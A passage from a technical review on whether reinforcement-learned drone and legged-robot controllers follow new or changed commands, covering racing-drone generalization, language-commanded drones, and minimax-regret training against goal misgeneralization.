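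Let *J*_read be the highest average reward that any policy can earn with the command as an input, and *J*_blind the highest without it. If the rest of the observation determines the command, the two are equal, because a policy can infer the command without receiving it. If the command varies independently of the rest of the observation and different commands require different flights, *J*_read is higher, and training favors policies that use the command. This argument applies even to policies that have no cameras or language input and are trained without demonstrations.

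Reinforcement learning has one advantage over imitation here, because a policy that learns by trial and error loses reward when it flies to the wrong place. A model that imitates recordings of correct movements never experiences the result of such a mistake. But the policy loses reward for ignoring its command only if training includes situations where the scene suggests one destination and the command another. The CoinRun training levels contained no such conflict.

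A drone's observation includes its own motion, which can make the command redundant. Suppose each episode starts from a hover, with the waypoint placed at random to the left or right. At the first step, the command provides one bit of information about where to fly. A second later, the drone is moving left at 5 m/s, and the policy can infer the command from its velocity. From then on, continuing in the current direction earns nearly as much reward as reading the command. Training would therefore produce a policy that follows the command at the start of a flight but may ignore a change midway, even though the commands were randomized.

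No experiment described here isolates this effect in a drone, but the robot arms in *When Vision Overrides Language* did something similar. They poured the wrong drink at the end of a two-step task more often than they picked up the wrong can in a one-step task. When told only to put an apple on a tray, they often then added a banana, as they had in training.

Changing the command within each episode, as Bøhn and colleagues did, should give the policy a reason to use it, because the aircraft's motion often differs from the latest command. Hwangbo and colleagues' random starting velocities have a similar effect. Relative waypoint positions also help because they give the policy fewer other clues to its destination.

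### Drones that follow written commands

In *GRaD-Nav++*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a quadrotor policy under nearly the conditions the argument calls for. In one room, the drone had to pass a gate on the left, on the right, above or through the middle, and then fly to a ladder, a cart or a monitor. The policy trained on eight of these 12 tasks. Each simulated drone received one of the eight at random, so the policy could not infer the task from the room. The reward depended on following a reference path for that task. Training used a form of reinforcement learning in which the simulator directly calculates how each action affects the reward.

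| Successful flights | Trained tasks | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 20 of 24 | 9 of 12 |
| Real drone | 16 of 24 | 6 of 12 |

A policy that ignored its instructions and always flew the same route could complete only one of the eight trained tasks, or about 3 flights in 24. The results are therefore good evidence that this policy used its command. However, the drone passed the second half of the task if it finished closer to the right object than to the other two, which is a lenient standard. The new tasks combined familiar parts, and Chen and colleagues report that the policy fails when every part of an instruction is new.

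Independent commands were not enough on their own. In another version, the researchers replaced the component that interprets images and language with a simple code for each task, and the policy succeeded in 1 of 24 flights on the trained tasks. Training gave this policy a reason to use the code, but the policy had lost most of the information from the camera and could hardly have located the objects. A version trained with PPO succeeded in none, but it was trained for only 10 million steps, compared with the 500 million that Green and colleagues used for racing.

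Chen and colleagues also changed an instruction in flight, from "left of the gate, then the ladder" to "right of the gate, then the monitor" at step 100. The drone completed the new task. This is the closest any of these drone studies comes to an operator changing a mission midway, but the paper presents only one such flight. The component that reads the instruction updates every ten steps, so a new command could go unread for up to 0.4 seconds at the real drone's 25 steps a second.

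Some drones cannot receive a new instruction during a flight. In its simulated tests, *Exp2VLA* (2026) converts the instruction into numbers once, at the start of each episode, and uses them throughout. A new instruction typed during the flight would have no effect, however well the policy had learned to follow the first one.

Reinforcement learning can also improve a drone that first learned by imitation. In *UAV-Flow++*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on recorded flights for commands such as approaching, orbiting or passing an object, then let it practise in simulation with a reward for completing the task. Success on 273 new episodes rose from 75.58% to 93.16%. Some scenes may suggest the right manoeuvre, however, so the success rate alone cannot show whether the model read the command or guessed it.

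Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Fly as Instructed*, tested this in simulation. They started a drone twice from the same state, each time with an instruction that had a different meaning, and counted the pair as a success only if the drone carried out both. A policy that ignored the instruction could complete at most one.

| Model | Single instructions | Pairs with different meanings | Pairs with the same meaning |
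|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' model | 80.6% | 56.4% | 38.2% |
| WorldVLN | 42.2% | 18.4% | 5.2% |
| Pi0-UAV | 33.2% | 20.8% | 9.2% |
| OpenVLA-UAV | 26.4% | 13.6% | 8.2% |

The scores in the second column look worse than they are, because a pair offers two chances to fail. WorldVLN completed 42.2% of single instructions, so if its failures were unrelated, it should complete about 18% of pairs, which it did. Its low pair score therefore seems to reflect generally poor flying or understanding more than a habit of repeating one manoeuvre. By the same calculation, Zhou and colleagues' own model should complete 65% of pairs, but it completed somewhat fewer. The calculation is rough because the single instructions and the pairs may differ in difficulty.

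Success rates depend heavily on the test. *WorldVLN* (2026) reports success of 79.12% with fixed wording and 78.02% with free wording on an earlier set of drone tasks, far above the same model's results here. Figures from different tests are therefore a poor basis for comparing two language-commanded drones.

Zhou and colleagues first trained their model on demonstrations. They then trained it to avoid obstacles, using imitation of its own successful flights and direct feedback from the simulator. The basic version never stopped correctly in 521 test flights because it had no way to end a task. Adding the obstacle training and a separate component that tracks which parts of the instruction are complete raised correct stopping to 77.0%.

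The most troubling result is in the last column of the table, where every model did worse on pairs of instructions with the same meaning than on pairs with different meanings. Same-meaning pairs should be easier, because both instructions call for the same flight. These drones respond partly to the wording of their instructions instead of the meaning. Sending a waypoint as coordinates avoids that problem, which is one reason to keep written language out of the part of the controller that must act on commands quickly.

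## What racing drones do when the course changes

Moving a gate on a race course gives the drone a new waypoint without requiring it to interpret language, so experiments with moved gates are the most direct flight evidence of how learned controllers respond to new waypoints. Most of these experiments took place in simulation.

A course can differ from the training courses at takeoff, or it can change during the flight. Green and colleagues tested only the first case. Their formal task description keeps the layout fixed for a whole run, and they list moving gates among the conditions they have not yet characterised.

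A policy that observes only two gates at a time and has no memory responds the same way whether a gate beyond those two is moved during flight or before take-off.

A change to the next gate is harder because the drone's speed, tilt and direction suit the old position, and it may have too little time to correct them. With a sideways acceleration *a*, a drone needs at least √(2*d*/*a*) seconds to move *d* metres to the side. For a gate that moves 3 metres and an acceleration of 10 m/s², that is 0.77 seconds, or nearly 12 metres of flight at 15 m/s. If the drone must also stop its sideways motion before the gate, it needs 1.1 seconds and about 16 metres. A drone may therefore respond to a last-moment change and still miss the gate.

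### Policies trained on one track

Green and colleagues took a policy that had learned to fly a track called Figure 8 and added one gate on its existing path, so the drone could have passed the gate by flying its usual lap. The drone cleared the gate, but then became unstable and crashed.

This was a loss of control. It also shows that the policy was using its gate inputs, because otherwise the drone would have flown its usual lap. While the extra gate is next, all 24 numbers describing gates differ from those the policy received there in training. Once the drone has passed it, the next two gates are the usual ones again. If the drone had still been in its usual position and state of motion, its inputs would have been like those in training and it would have flown on normally. The drone had therefore probably already left its usual path because of the unfamiliar numbers, and the policy had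 not learned how to recover.

In a second test, a policy trained on the Big S track flew a track called Kidney. It turned right at the first gate, which was correct for Big S but not for Kidney, and crashed.

The policy was probably not competently pursuing an old goal, even though the wrong turn looks more like a continuation of the old task. There was no Big S gate to the right for the drone to reach. The policy's training also wasn't diverse enough to build robust skills, which is Langosco and colleagues' first condition for goal misgeneralization. The turn fits their description of a policy that memorises actions. One way to check would be to move Kidney's second gate and see whether the policy's first actions change at all.

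Green and colleagues attribute both crashes to "implicit trajectory tracking". Unlike a conventional tracking controller, their policies received no path to follow, but on a single track they seem to have learned little more than one sequence of states and actions that earned a high reward. Song and colleagues had suggested earlier that a policy can learn a fixed layout in this way.

Green and colleagues also plotted the reward the critic predicted at different horizontal positions of the drone around the first gate of the Split-S track, keeping the rest of the observation fixed. For a policy trained only on that track, the predicted reward was high in one narrow corridor, while for a policy trained on many tracks it was high across a broad region leading through the gate.

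The maps are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it. The critic was trained on one track, with data only from places the drone visited, so its values elsewhere are extrapolations. The policy, not the critic, flies the drone, and the two can learn different proxies, as they did in CoinRun.

### Competent flight under an old rule

A simulation by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, comes closer than either crash to a clear case of competent flight toward an old objective. Their main project was a quadrotor 38 cm wide and 10 cm high that tilts to fly through gaps measuring 60 by 20 cm. For comparison, they also trained policies under a rule like that of ordinary racing. The drone's centre had to pass within 5 cm of the gate's centre, but the drone could be tilted at any angle. They then tested these policies on narrow,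 tilted gaps centred on the same points.

| Course | All three gates, old rule | First narrow gap | All three narrow gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 4 | 98.4% | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| Track 5 | 94.1% | 78.8% | 0.0% |

The policies could still fly accurately through the centre points, but their tilt was wrong for the gaps. Like a drone that races on after an abort, they were continuing an old task. The training reward was at fault, since nothing in it had encouraged the right tilt.

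The drone happened to approach the first gap at nearly the required tilt, often within 10 degrees. At the later gaps the error often reached 20 degrees, and no flight got through the second gap. A tester who saw only the 78.8% result at the first gap could easily conclude, wrongly, that the policy takes the gap's angle into account.

Policies trained on the narrow gaps did much better when Wu and colleagues tested them under the racing rule, completing 93.2% of runs on Track 4 and 70.2% on Track 5. When they failed, they had usually passed too far from the centre along the gap's long side, where their training had allowed more room.

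### One policy for many tracks

Green and colleagues' remedy for memorised laps was to train a single policy on many tracks at once. Each of the 96 simulated drones had its own track, and every update of the policy used flights from all of them. A program generated the tracks as follows:

1. It picks random points inside the flying area, with a minimum horizontal distance between them.
2. It fits a smooth closed curve to the points.
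3. It places gates at equal distances along the curve, each facing along it.
4. If any gates are too close together or too near the edge of the area, it discards the track and starts again.

The curve guarantees that at least one smooth path leads through all the gates. When the researchers instead chose gate positions and angles uniformly at random, the policy's score on unseen tracks fell by about half, from 0.165 to 0.081. The score combines success rate and speed. A successful run scores 1 divided by its fastest lap time in seconds, and a failed run scores 0.

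A track stops being useful once the policy no longer improves on it. For each track, the training program calculates the rank correlation ρ between time and reward over the last 600 rounds of training flights. A value near 0 means that reward has levelled off. The program then replaces the track with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 1000ρ²)

The program always replaces a track when ρ, which measures the change in reward, is 0. The probability of replacement falls to about 9% when ρ is 0.1 and about 1% when ρ is 0.3. A fall in reward has the same effect as an equal rise because the probability depends on ρ². The program made about 3,000 replacements in one training run, or roughly 31 for each simulated drone.

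Replacing tracks helped only modestly. Without weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, the policy trained with no replacements scored 0.100. Replacing tracks at random lowered the score by 3%, and replacing them when reward levelled off raised it by 10%. The best policy, which scored 0.165, also used a small amount of weight decay, so weight decay seems to have contributed more than the replacement rule. Ten times as much weight decay harmed performance or made training unstable.

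The test used 40 tracks that the policy had never flown, nine designed by people and 31 from the generator. The drone flew each track 25 times from slightly different starting positions. A run counted as a success if the drone completed at least one lap and did not crash.

The generalist policy succeeded in 69.8% of runs, so it usually followed the new gate positions. A version that received camera images succeeded in 60.8%, and policies trained on a single track succeeded in 0.0%. The success rate does not show why the generalist failed in the other 30% of runs. It more likely lost control than returned to an old course, because the tracks had changed throughout training and there was no single old course to return to.

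Most of the test tracks came from the same generator as the training tracks, which probably made the test easier. Green and colleagues note that the policy's performance on other kinds of track is unknown. They also flew the generalist on a real drone, with a motion-capture system supplying its position. The drone completed all six laps on each of four human-designed tracks.

| Track | Generalist, simulated lap | Single-track policy, simulated lap | Generalist, real lap |
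|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 8 | 2.94 s | 2.55 s | 3.27 s |
| Big S | 4.51 s | 4.10 s | 4.63 s |
| Kidney | 3.20 s | 2.34 s | 3.51 s |
| Split-S | 5.14 s | 4.70 s | 5.28 s |

Green and colleagues describe the generalist as 14.52% slower than the specialists, calculating the difference as a share of the generalist's own lap time. Its laps took about 18% longer than the specialists' on average, from 9% longer on Split-S to 37% on Kidney. In a separate comparison on Split-S, the generalist took 5.42 seconds, close to the 5.67 and 5.38 seconds of two conventional controllers that plan ahead and need tuning for each track.

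Adding a recurrent network, which gives the policy a memory by carrying information from one step to the next, left lap times similar but made the policy succeed less often and lowered its score by 13%.

### Forgetting earlier tracks

The order of training matters too. Green and colleagues trained one policy on the four tracks in turn, for 125 million steps each. The policy learned every track well, but its success on earlier tracks fell to zero as soon as training moved to the next one, and it never recovered.

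This result is compatible with Brown and Young's maze experiment, where old goals continued to influence policies after retraining, because the two experiments measured different things. Green and colleagues measured whether the policy could still complete an old track, while Brown and Young measured which of two objects a competent policy preferred. A racing policy could lose the skill to fly its first track and still turn the wrong way on a third because of its training on the first.

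An operator who retrains a drone for a new site should therefore not assume that it can still fly at the old one. Retraining is faster when it starts from the generalist. After a further 100 million steps on one track, the generalist flew faster laps than a specialist trained from scratch, and on average it converged in 23% of the iterations the specialist needed. It would be sensible to test it again on the other tracks afterwards, since this further training could also make it worse on them.

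### Why the same method scored 100% and 2.4%

Before Green and colleagues' work, the leading method for unseen tracks came from Wang and colleagues, in the same laboratory at the University of Zurich. They train one policy to fly the drone and another to design tracks for it by moving the gates.

All 100 simulated drones start on a simple oval with eight gates. After every 100 updates of the racing policy, the track designer may shift each gate by up to 1 metre along each horizontal axis and 0.2 metres vertically, and turn it by up to 6 degrees. These changes accumulate, so the tracks gradually become more varied. The designer earns the most reward for tracks that rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles for difficulty, which are hard for the racing policy but not impossible. If the drone fails a track completely in three consecutive evaluations, that track returns to the original oval.

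In Wang and colleagues' simulations, the resulting policy completed every run on six unseen tracks. A policy trained only on the oval completed none of them. Policies trained with random gate shifts, or with a particle filter that selects training tracks, each completed two of the six tracks. On a real drone, Wang and colleagues' policy flew nine laps of each track without failing.

When Green and colleagues tested the same method, it succeeded in only 2.4% of runs, even after they limited the drone's thrust to 6 newtons to help it cope with new tracks. The two results are compatible because the tests were so different.

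| | Wang and colleagues' test | Green and colleagues' test |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen tracks | 6 | 40 |
| Source of the tracks | Chosen by the researchers | 9 designed by people, 31 generated |
| Success of the method | 100% | 2.4% |

Green and colleagues list the earlier policy as finishing Figure 8, Big S and Kidney, with the same lap times that Wang and colleagues had reported. It crashed on Split-S, which has two gates stacked vertically. In Wang and colleagues' training, the track designer could raise or lower a gate by only 0.2 metres at a time, so producing such a layout would have taken many adjustments.

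In Wang and colleagues' comparison, every policy completed either all or none of its runs on a given unseen track, so repeating the flights added little evidence. The 100% result is best read as six tracks out of six.

The 2.4% also needs some caution, because it doesn't match the score of 0.0222 that Green and colleagues give the earlier policy. With laps of about 5 seconds, a 2.4% success rate would produce a score of only about 0.005, and a score of 0.0222 would require success on about 11% of runs. The thrust limit, or the way they averaged successful runs, may explain the mismatch. Either success rate is far below the generalist's.

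Speed is harder to compare. Green and colleagues report that their generalist was 37.73% faster than the earlier policy on the three tracks both completed. But their specialist was also faster, flying Figure 8 in 2.55 seconds against 4.26 seconds for Wang and colleagues' specialist, so much of the difference may come from the simulated drone or the reward settings rather than how each team trained its policy to handle new tracks. The earlier policy was 11% slower than the specialist from its own paper on Figure 8 and 19% faster on Big S.

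### Gates that move during a lap

Wang and colleagues also tested a course that changes during the flight. In a simulated Figure 8, the third and fourth gates moved from side to side at constant speed. Training had never included moving gates.

| Gate movement | Tracks adapted by a second policy | Random gate shifts | Particle filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ±0.5 m at 0.6 m/s | 100% | 93.75% | 54.69% |
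| ±1 m at 0.6 m/s | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ±2 m at 0.6 m/s | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ±2 m at 0.75 m/s | 31.25% | Not tested | Not tested |

The policy in the first column followed the changed gate positions, at least up to 0.6 m/s. A drone flying a memorised lap would have missed a gate 2 metres from its usual place.

The other two policies failed when the range grew from 0.5 to 1 metre, although the gates moved no faster. They probably failed because the gates were too far from their usual places, which is the same difficulty as a course that is already new at take-off. Wang and colleagues' own policy failed when the speed rose but the range stayed at 2 metres, so it failed for a different reason. The policy observes the gate's current position but not its velocity, so it cannot aim for where the gate will be and has to keep correcting its path until it arrives.

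The success rate fell steeply, from 100% to 31.25%, when the gate moved only 0.15 m/s faster. Testing the drone at 0.6 m/s would not have warned an operator of this drop. The success rates don't show whether the drones hit the frame or flew past the gate, so the failures could be small timing errors or a complete loss of control.

A slowly moving gate is also easier to follow than a new waypoint that appears suddenly. If the policy acts 50 times a second, a gate moving at 0.6 m/s shifts 1.2 centimetres between actions. An operator who moves a waypoint 3 metres makes a change 250 times as large in one step. The moving-gate results are therefore evidence that the policy can make continuous corrections during flight, but they give much less evidence about how it responds to sudden commands.

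### Practising with moving waypoints

Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a drone's control policy with waypoints that moved at random speeds of up to 2 m/s. The drone had to pass each waypoint at a required tilt, sometimes upside down. The policy receives the positions and required tilts of the next two waypoints and acts 100 times a second.

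| Waypoint speed | Success in simulation | Average distance from the waypoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 100% | 0.39 m |
| 1.6 m/s | 98% | 0.44 m |
| 2.2 m/s | 96% | 0.49 m |
| 2.8 m/s | 92% | 0.61 m |
| 3.4 m/s | 78% | 0.63 m |

Success declined gradually at the last three speeds, which were beyond the training range. Supporters of varied training would expect this because the policy was trained to follow moving waypoints. However, the results are only loosely comparable with those of Wang and colleagues because the manoeuvres, tracks and definitions of success differ. In Han and colleagues' test, the drone only had to cross the waypoint's plane within a set distance of the waypoint's centre. If the waypoint were a small physical frame, an average miss of 0.63 metres could mean a collision.

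Han and colleagues attribute this performance partly to fast computation. Their network responds in 0.3 milliseconds, whereas the planning method they compared it with needed about 1.5 seconds to produce a path. In that time, a gate moving at 1 m/s would travel 1.5 metres from the position the planner had used.

The researchers also repeatedly flew a real drone upside down through a gate moving sideways at about 1 m/s. A motion-capture system tracked the gate and sent its position to the policy. This is good evidence that a learned controller can follow a changing waypoint on real hardware. Like the simulations, though, the test involved smooth motion rather than a sudden change of destination.

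### Following a gap by camera

Wu and colleagues' tilting quadrotor had to locate its target, a gap, with a camera, without being given the gap's position or its own velocity. The researchers first trained a policy by reinforcement learning with exact positions, then trained a second policy to copy the first one's actions from camera images and basic motion data.

The policy trained only on stationary gaps. In real flights, a person rotated or raised the frame by hand as the drone approached, and the drone adjusted its path and tilt and flew through. These flights were demonstrations and do not establish a success rate.

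Domain randomization seems to have made this possible. In the simulator, random forces pushed the drone off course, and its response to commands varied. A camera registers only relative motion, so a drone pushed to the left receives much the same images as one whose target moves to the right. Training had therefore included something very similar to following a moving gap.

To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues trained two camera policies to copy the same first-stage policy, one with randomization and one without. The policy trained with randomization could fly through much faster-moving gaps. When the gap moved at 3 m/s or more, this policy kept the target in the camera's view, while the other quickly lost sight of it. A designer can therefore prepare a policy for some changes without training on them directly, as long as another disturbance used in training produces similar observations.

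Wu and colleagues also simulated a more abrupt change, in which the gap moved sideways at 1 m/s and stopped suddenly when the drone reached a chosen distance.

| Distance when the gap stopped | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 m | The drone flew through |
| 1 m | The drone hit the frame |
| 0.5 m | The drone flew through |

At 2 metres, the drone had room to correct its path. At 0.5 metres, it was already aligned well enough that the change had little effect. At 1 metre, it was still misaligned but too close to recover. If it was flying at 4 m/s, the speed limit that training encouraged, it would cover that metre in a quarter of a second.

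Wu and colleagues attribute the collision to the tight geometry, which would make it a physical limit rather than a failure to use the gap's new position. That is plausible, but this policy has a memory, so the gap's earlier motion could also have influenced its actions. Starting another controller from the same state would test whether the gap was still passable. Testing only 2 metres and half a metre would not have revealed the problem.

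### Replanning around moved waypoints

An older approach gives the new waypoints to a planner. In *Multi-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning for Time-Optimal Quadrotor Re-planning* (Ryou, Wang and Karaman, 2023), the learned policy sets only the drone's flight time between waypoints and how heavily to weight the smoothness of each stretch. An ordinary optimisation program then calculates a smooth path through the waypoints, and a conventional controller flies the drone along it.

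The optimisation must produce a path through every current waypoint, so the policy cannot steer the drone back to an old one. The policy can still choose timings that the drone cannot manage. The drone would then stray from the correct path through a loss of control rather than by continuing an old task.

Partway through a flight, Ryou and colleagues moved the remaining waypoints and rotated the headings required at them. They compared their policy with a method that recalculated the path but kept the old timings. The table gives the average distance between the drone and its planned path.

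| Largest change to the waypoints | Old timings, simulated | Learned timings, simulated | Old timings, real | Learned timings, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 cm | 9 cm | 14 cm | 13 cm |
| 1 m and 15° | 16 cm | 9 cm | 12 cm | 13 cm |
| 2 m and 30° | 26 cm | 11 cm | 15 cm | 13 cm |
| 3 m and 45° | 36 cm | 13 cm | 19 cm | 13 cm |

With learned timings, the drone's position error hardly grew as the waypoints moved farther. The advantage was smaller on the real drone, where the old timings also worked fairly well. Heading was less accurate. After the largest changes, the average heading error with learned timings was 27 degrees in simulation and 18 degrees in real flight, both above the researchers' 15-degree limit for an acceptable path.

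In another experiment with a real drone, two gates kept moving during the flight. The policy produced new timings in under 2 milliseconds, while the full conventional method takes several minutes. The planner left the first part of the current path unchanged to allow for computing and communication delays, so the drone still could not act on a new waypoint immediately.

Ryou and colleagues also formulate the problem mathematically so that the waypoint directly ahead stays in place and only later ones change. This gives the drone more time to respond than if an operator moved its next gate. They acknowledge that the policy still fails on some sequences of waypoints and has no performance guarantee.

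## How much variety in training is enough, and how to measure it

Han and colleagues trained their drone with moving waypoints, and it then followed them well. To get the same result with an operator's commands, a designer must decide how often to change the commands in training and how widely to vary them. Changing them in only a few episodes may not be enough, because a policy loses very little reward by ignoring a rare command.

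### When ignoring a command costs too little

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out the theory in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They compare the goal that the designer intends with a proxy, and divide situations into two kinds:

- In a non-distinguishing situation, every policy that is perfect by the proxy is also perfect by the intended goal.
- In a distinguishing situation, some policy that is perfect by the proxy falls short of the best possible score on the intended goal by more than an amount *C*.

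Suppose a drone should fly to its latest waypoint, and the proxy goal is to fly to the first waypoint it received. An episode is distinguishing if the waypoint jumps to the other side of the room and non-distinguishing if it never changes.

The expected value *V*(π; θ), scaled to run from 0 to 1, is the average total reward that policy π earns in situation θ, with later rewards counting for less. Distinguishing situations make up a share α of training and a share β of service. Training rarely finds the best possible policy, so we assume it finds one whose average value is within ε of the best.

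Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if α is no larger than ε, some policy passes training, pursues the proxy perfectly in service, and falls short of the best possible average there by more than β*C*. To prove this, they construct a policy that follows the proxy everywhere. It loses nothing in ordinary episodes and at most 1 in each distinguishing one, so its average training loss is at most α. In service, it loses more than *C* in a share β of episodes.

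For example, suppose the waypoint changes in 0.5% of training episodes, and training stops once the policy's average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. A policy that ignores every change loses at most 0.005 on average, so it passes. If 80% of flights in service contain a change, and ignoring it lowers a flight's score by just over 0.5, the same policy's average falls more than 0.4 below the best possible. If the best possible average were 0.9, the policy would average less than 0.5.

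The theorem shows that training can return such a policy, but not how often it will. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to greatly reduce the failure.

The more frequent the changes, the smaller the fraction of them a policy can fail to respond to and still pass. If a policy flies perfectly except that it fails to respond to a fraction *f* of the changes, with a penalty of 0.5 for each, it still passes if α × 0.5 × *f* is at most 0.01.

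| Training episodes with a change | Changes the policy can ignore and still pass |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | All |
| 2% | All |
| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 100% | 2% |

The reward a policy loses by ignoring a command matters as much as how often such commands appear in training. If ignoring a small change of waypoint loses only 0.05 in reward, a policy can ignore a fifth of such changes even when every training episode contains one. A designer can therefore also strengthen the incentive to obey by increasing the reward for it.

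### Training on the situations the policy gets wrong

An alternative is to stop judging the policy by its average. Regret is the amount by which a policy falls short of the best possible value in a particular situation:

*G*(π; θ) = max *V*(π′; θ) − *V*(π; θ), where the maximum is over all policies π′

In minimax-regret training, a second program called the adversary picks the situations where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy trains on those. In the example, the adversary would pick only episodes with a changed waypoint. The policy that ignores changes would then lose more than 0.5 on average instead of 0.005 and would no longer pass.

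For this kind of training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable has an average value in service within ε of the best possible, whatever mix of the available situations it meets. The adversary could have chosen that same mix, so the policy's average regret in service cannot exceed its worst-case regret. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero because a policy that observes its situation can in principle act optimally in every one. With ε at 0.01, the shortfall in service is at most 0.01, rather than more than 0.4.

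The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The simulator can produce the distinguishing situations, although the designer need not know in advance which ones they are.
- The reward is correct in those situations.
- The policy observes what makes one situation different from another. If a drone should go left or right but has no input for the command, the best it can do is toss a coin, with a regret of 0.5 either way. The guarantee weakens by that amount.
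- The adversary finds the worst mix of situations. If it finds one that is only nearly the worst, the guarantee weakens in proportion.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that training on the lowest-scoring situations can fail when some situations offer little reward to any policy. An adversary that selects for low scores could keep moving the waypoint to a place no aircraft can reach, and the policy would learn nothing about following commands. Regret, the gap between the best possible score and the policy's, is zero for an impossible command because both scores are low.

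No program can check every situation, so practical methods approximate the adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two. The simpler one, a form of prioritized level replay, keeps a list of the 4,096 game levels it has found with the highest estimated regret. It sometimes samples new levels from the ordinary training distribution and estimates the policy's regret on them, and sometimes trains the policy on levels from the list. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to the levels it has just used, such as adding a wall, and estimates the regret on the edited levels.

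Both methods need an estimate of the best possible score. One version of the experiments used the highest score achieved so far on the level. Another calculated the true maximum, which is feasible in a small maze. For a drone, a conventional planner might provide the estimate, and it could be slow because it would not have to run in flight.

### How the methods compared in mazes

The experiments used simulated mice in small mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the regret-based methods with domain randomization, which draws training levels at random from a fixed distribution. They varied the share of training levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy, from 0.001% to 10%, and tested every policy on levels of this kind.

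| Maze | Usual training level | Test level | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

Below these shares, the mice still moved through the mazes competently but went for the corner, the dish or surplus keys. The researchers tried much longer training only in the dish maze, where it helped only slightly. The needed share differed tenfold between mazes, so a designer cannot apply a safe percentage from one task to another.

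The policy also shifted gradually from the wrong goal to the right one. The researchers moved the cheese to each of the 122 possible positions in one maze layout. As the share of distinguishing levels rose, the policy reached the cheese in more of these positions. A drone trained with too few changes might likewise obey some new waypoints and ignore others, so a handful of successful tests could make it look more reliable than it is.

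In the corner maze, every regret-based method learned the intended goal when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, while domain randomization needed 10%. ACCEL with the true maximum scores learned the intended goal in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including one in 100,000, but few designers will know the true maximum.

The other versions failed when distinguishing levels were rare enough. Level replay can repeat a level only after sampling it once, so it cannot help if the training distribution contains none of these levels. ACCEL could succeed even then, but only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. A flight simulator would similarly need to be able to move a waypoint mid-episode.

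ACCEL with estimated scores did worse than plain domain randomization in the keys-and-chests maze. The distinguishing levels had few chests, so the mouse seldom scored high by chance. This kept the estimate of the best possible score too low, which made the estimated regret too low as well. The same could happen with a drone that has never managed a sharp reversal. With no good reversal on record for comparison, the estimated regret would be too low, and the adversary would be unlikely to choose more reversals.

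*No Regrets* (2024) studies how to improve such estimates and proposes selecting levels by how much the policy can learn from each one, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested this approach against goal misgeneralization. The regret-based methods also took nearly twice as long to train as domain randomization, with a run in either cheese maze taking about 80 minutes on one graphics card instead of 40.

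### What has to vary for an aircraft

A command can differ from those used in training in its value, its timing, the aircraft's state when it arrives, or the other commands it is combined with. Much of the evidence on how to vary these comes from legged robots that follow commanded speeds and turning rates. Their success rates do not apply to aircraft, but their designers also have to choose which commands and conditions to sample in training.

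Drawing every command uniformly from its range rarely produces an order to stand still or one at the limits of every dimension. If three numbers range uniformly from −1 to 1, all three fall within 0.1 of zero only once in 1,000 draws, and all three fall within 0.1 of a limit just as rarely. A robot could therefore train on commands from the whole range and get very little practice at standing still. *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) reserves 10% of a four-legged robot's command draws for standing still and another 20% for the limits of all three command dimensions.

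**Timing.** Designers differ widely on when to change a command:

- In *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), a four-legged robot keeps one command for the whole episode.
- *PGTT* (2025) changes it once per episode, at a random moment, so that the policy meets abrupt changes.
- *PROOF* (2026) draws a new command every 4 to 8 seconds.
- The two-legged robot in *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Parameterized Locomotion Control of Bipedal Robots* (2021) gets one every 8 seconds, about ten in a full episode.

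These settings show common practice, but they don't show how much each choice helps. Bøhn and colleagues found that their aircraft controller learned faster when commands stayed constant, but they still changed the targets every 3 seconds. By each change, errors from before the previous one had shrunk to 22% of their original weight in the controller's running total. If two commands came half a second apart, those errors would still have 78% of their weight. A fixed 3-second interval never produces this situation, but random intervals that include short ones would.

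A policy without memory may not need to train on changing commands. In *Reinforcement Learning with Formal Performance Metrics for Quadcopter Attitude Control*, Bernini, Bessa and colleagues (2021) trained simulated quadrotor controllers on short episodes with a single command each, because earlier work had reported much poorer results from training on changing commands. In the tests, each controller flew for 20 seconds and received about 30 different target rotation rates. One of the best controllers, whose only inputs were its current rotation-rate errors on the three axes, came within 5% of the target in half a second for 97% of commands, compared with 71% for a conventional controller.

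That agrees with Andres and colleagues' finding that policies trained on one waypoint could fly several in a row. But the 97% is for a controller the researchers chose after testing many. Only 9 of about 5,000 met their full specification, which also covered overshooting the target and drifting away from it.

The difficulty of a command depends on the aircraft's state when the command arrives. A command that is easy for a slow aircraft may be impossible for a fast one. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) describes this problem in a robot with commanded speeds from a standstill to over 10 m/s. A randomly drawn command can be far from the robot's current speed, and a policy with a strong incentive to match it becomes unstable. The researchers therefore draw each new command from values near the current speed.

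This makes training more stable, but the robot gets little practice responding to a stop command at full speed. Ordinary software could split a large command change into a series of small ones, but the robot would respond more slowly. If the operator cannot accept that delay, training has to include large changes.

Starting episodes in many different states also helps. Bernini and colleagues attribute their controllers' ability to cope with faults to the wide range of starting speeds and rotations. When they limited one motor to 80% of its maximum power, the best controller still reached 94% of its targets in time, compared with 58% for the conventional one. The best controllers trained specifically for such faults reached 89% to 91%, so adding a relevant kind of variety does not guarantee an improvement.

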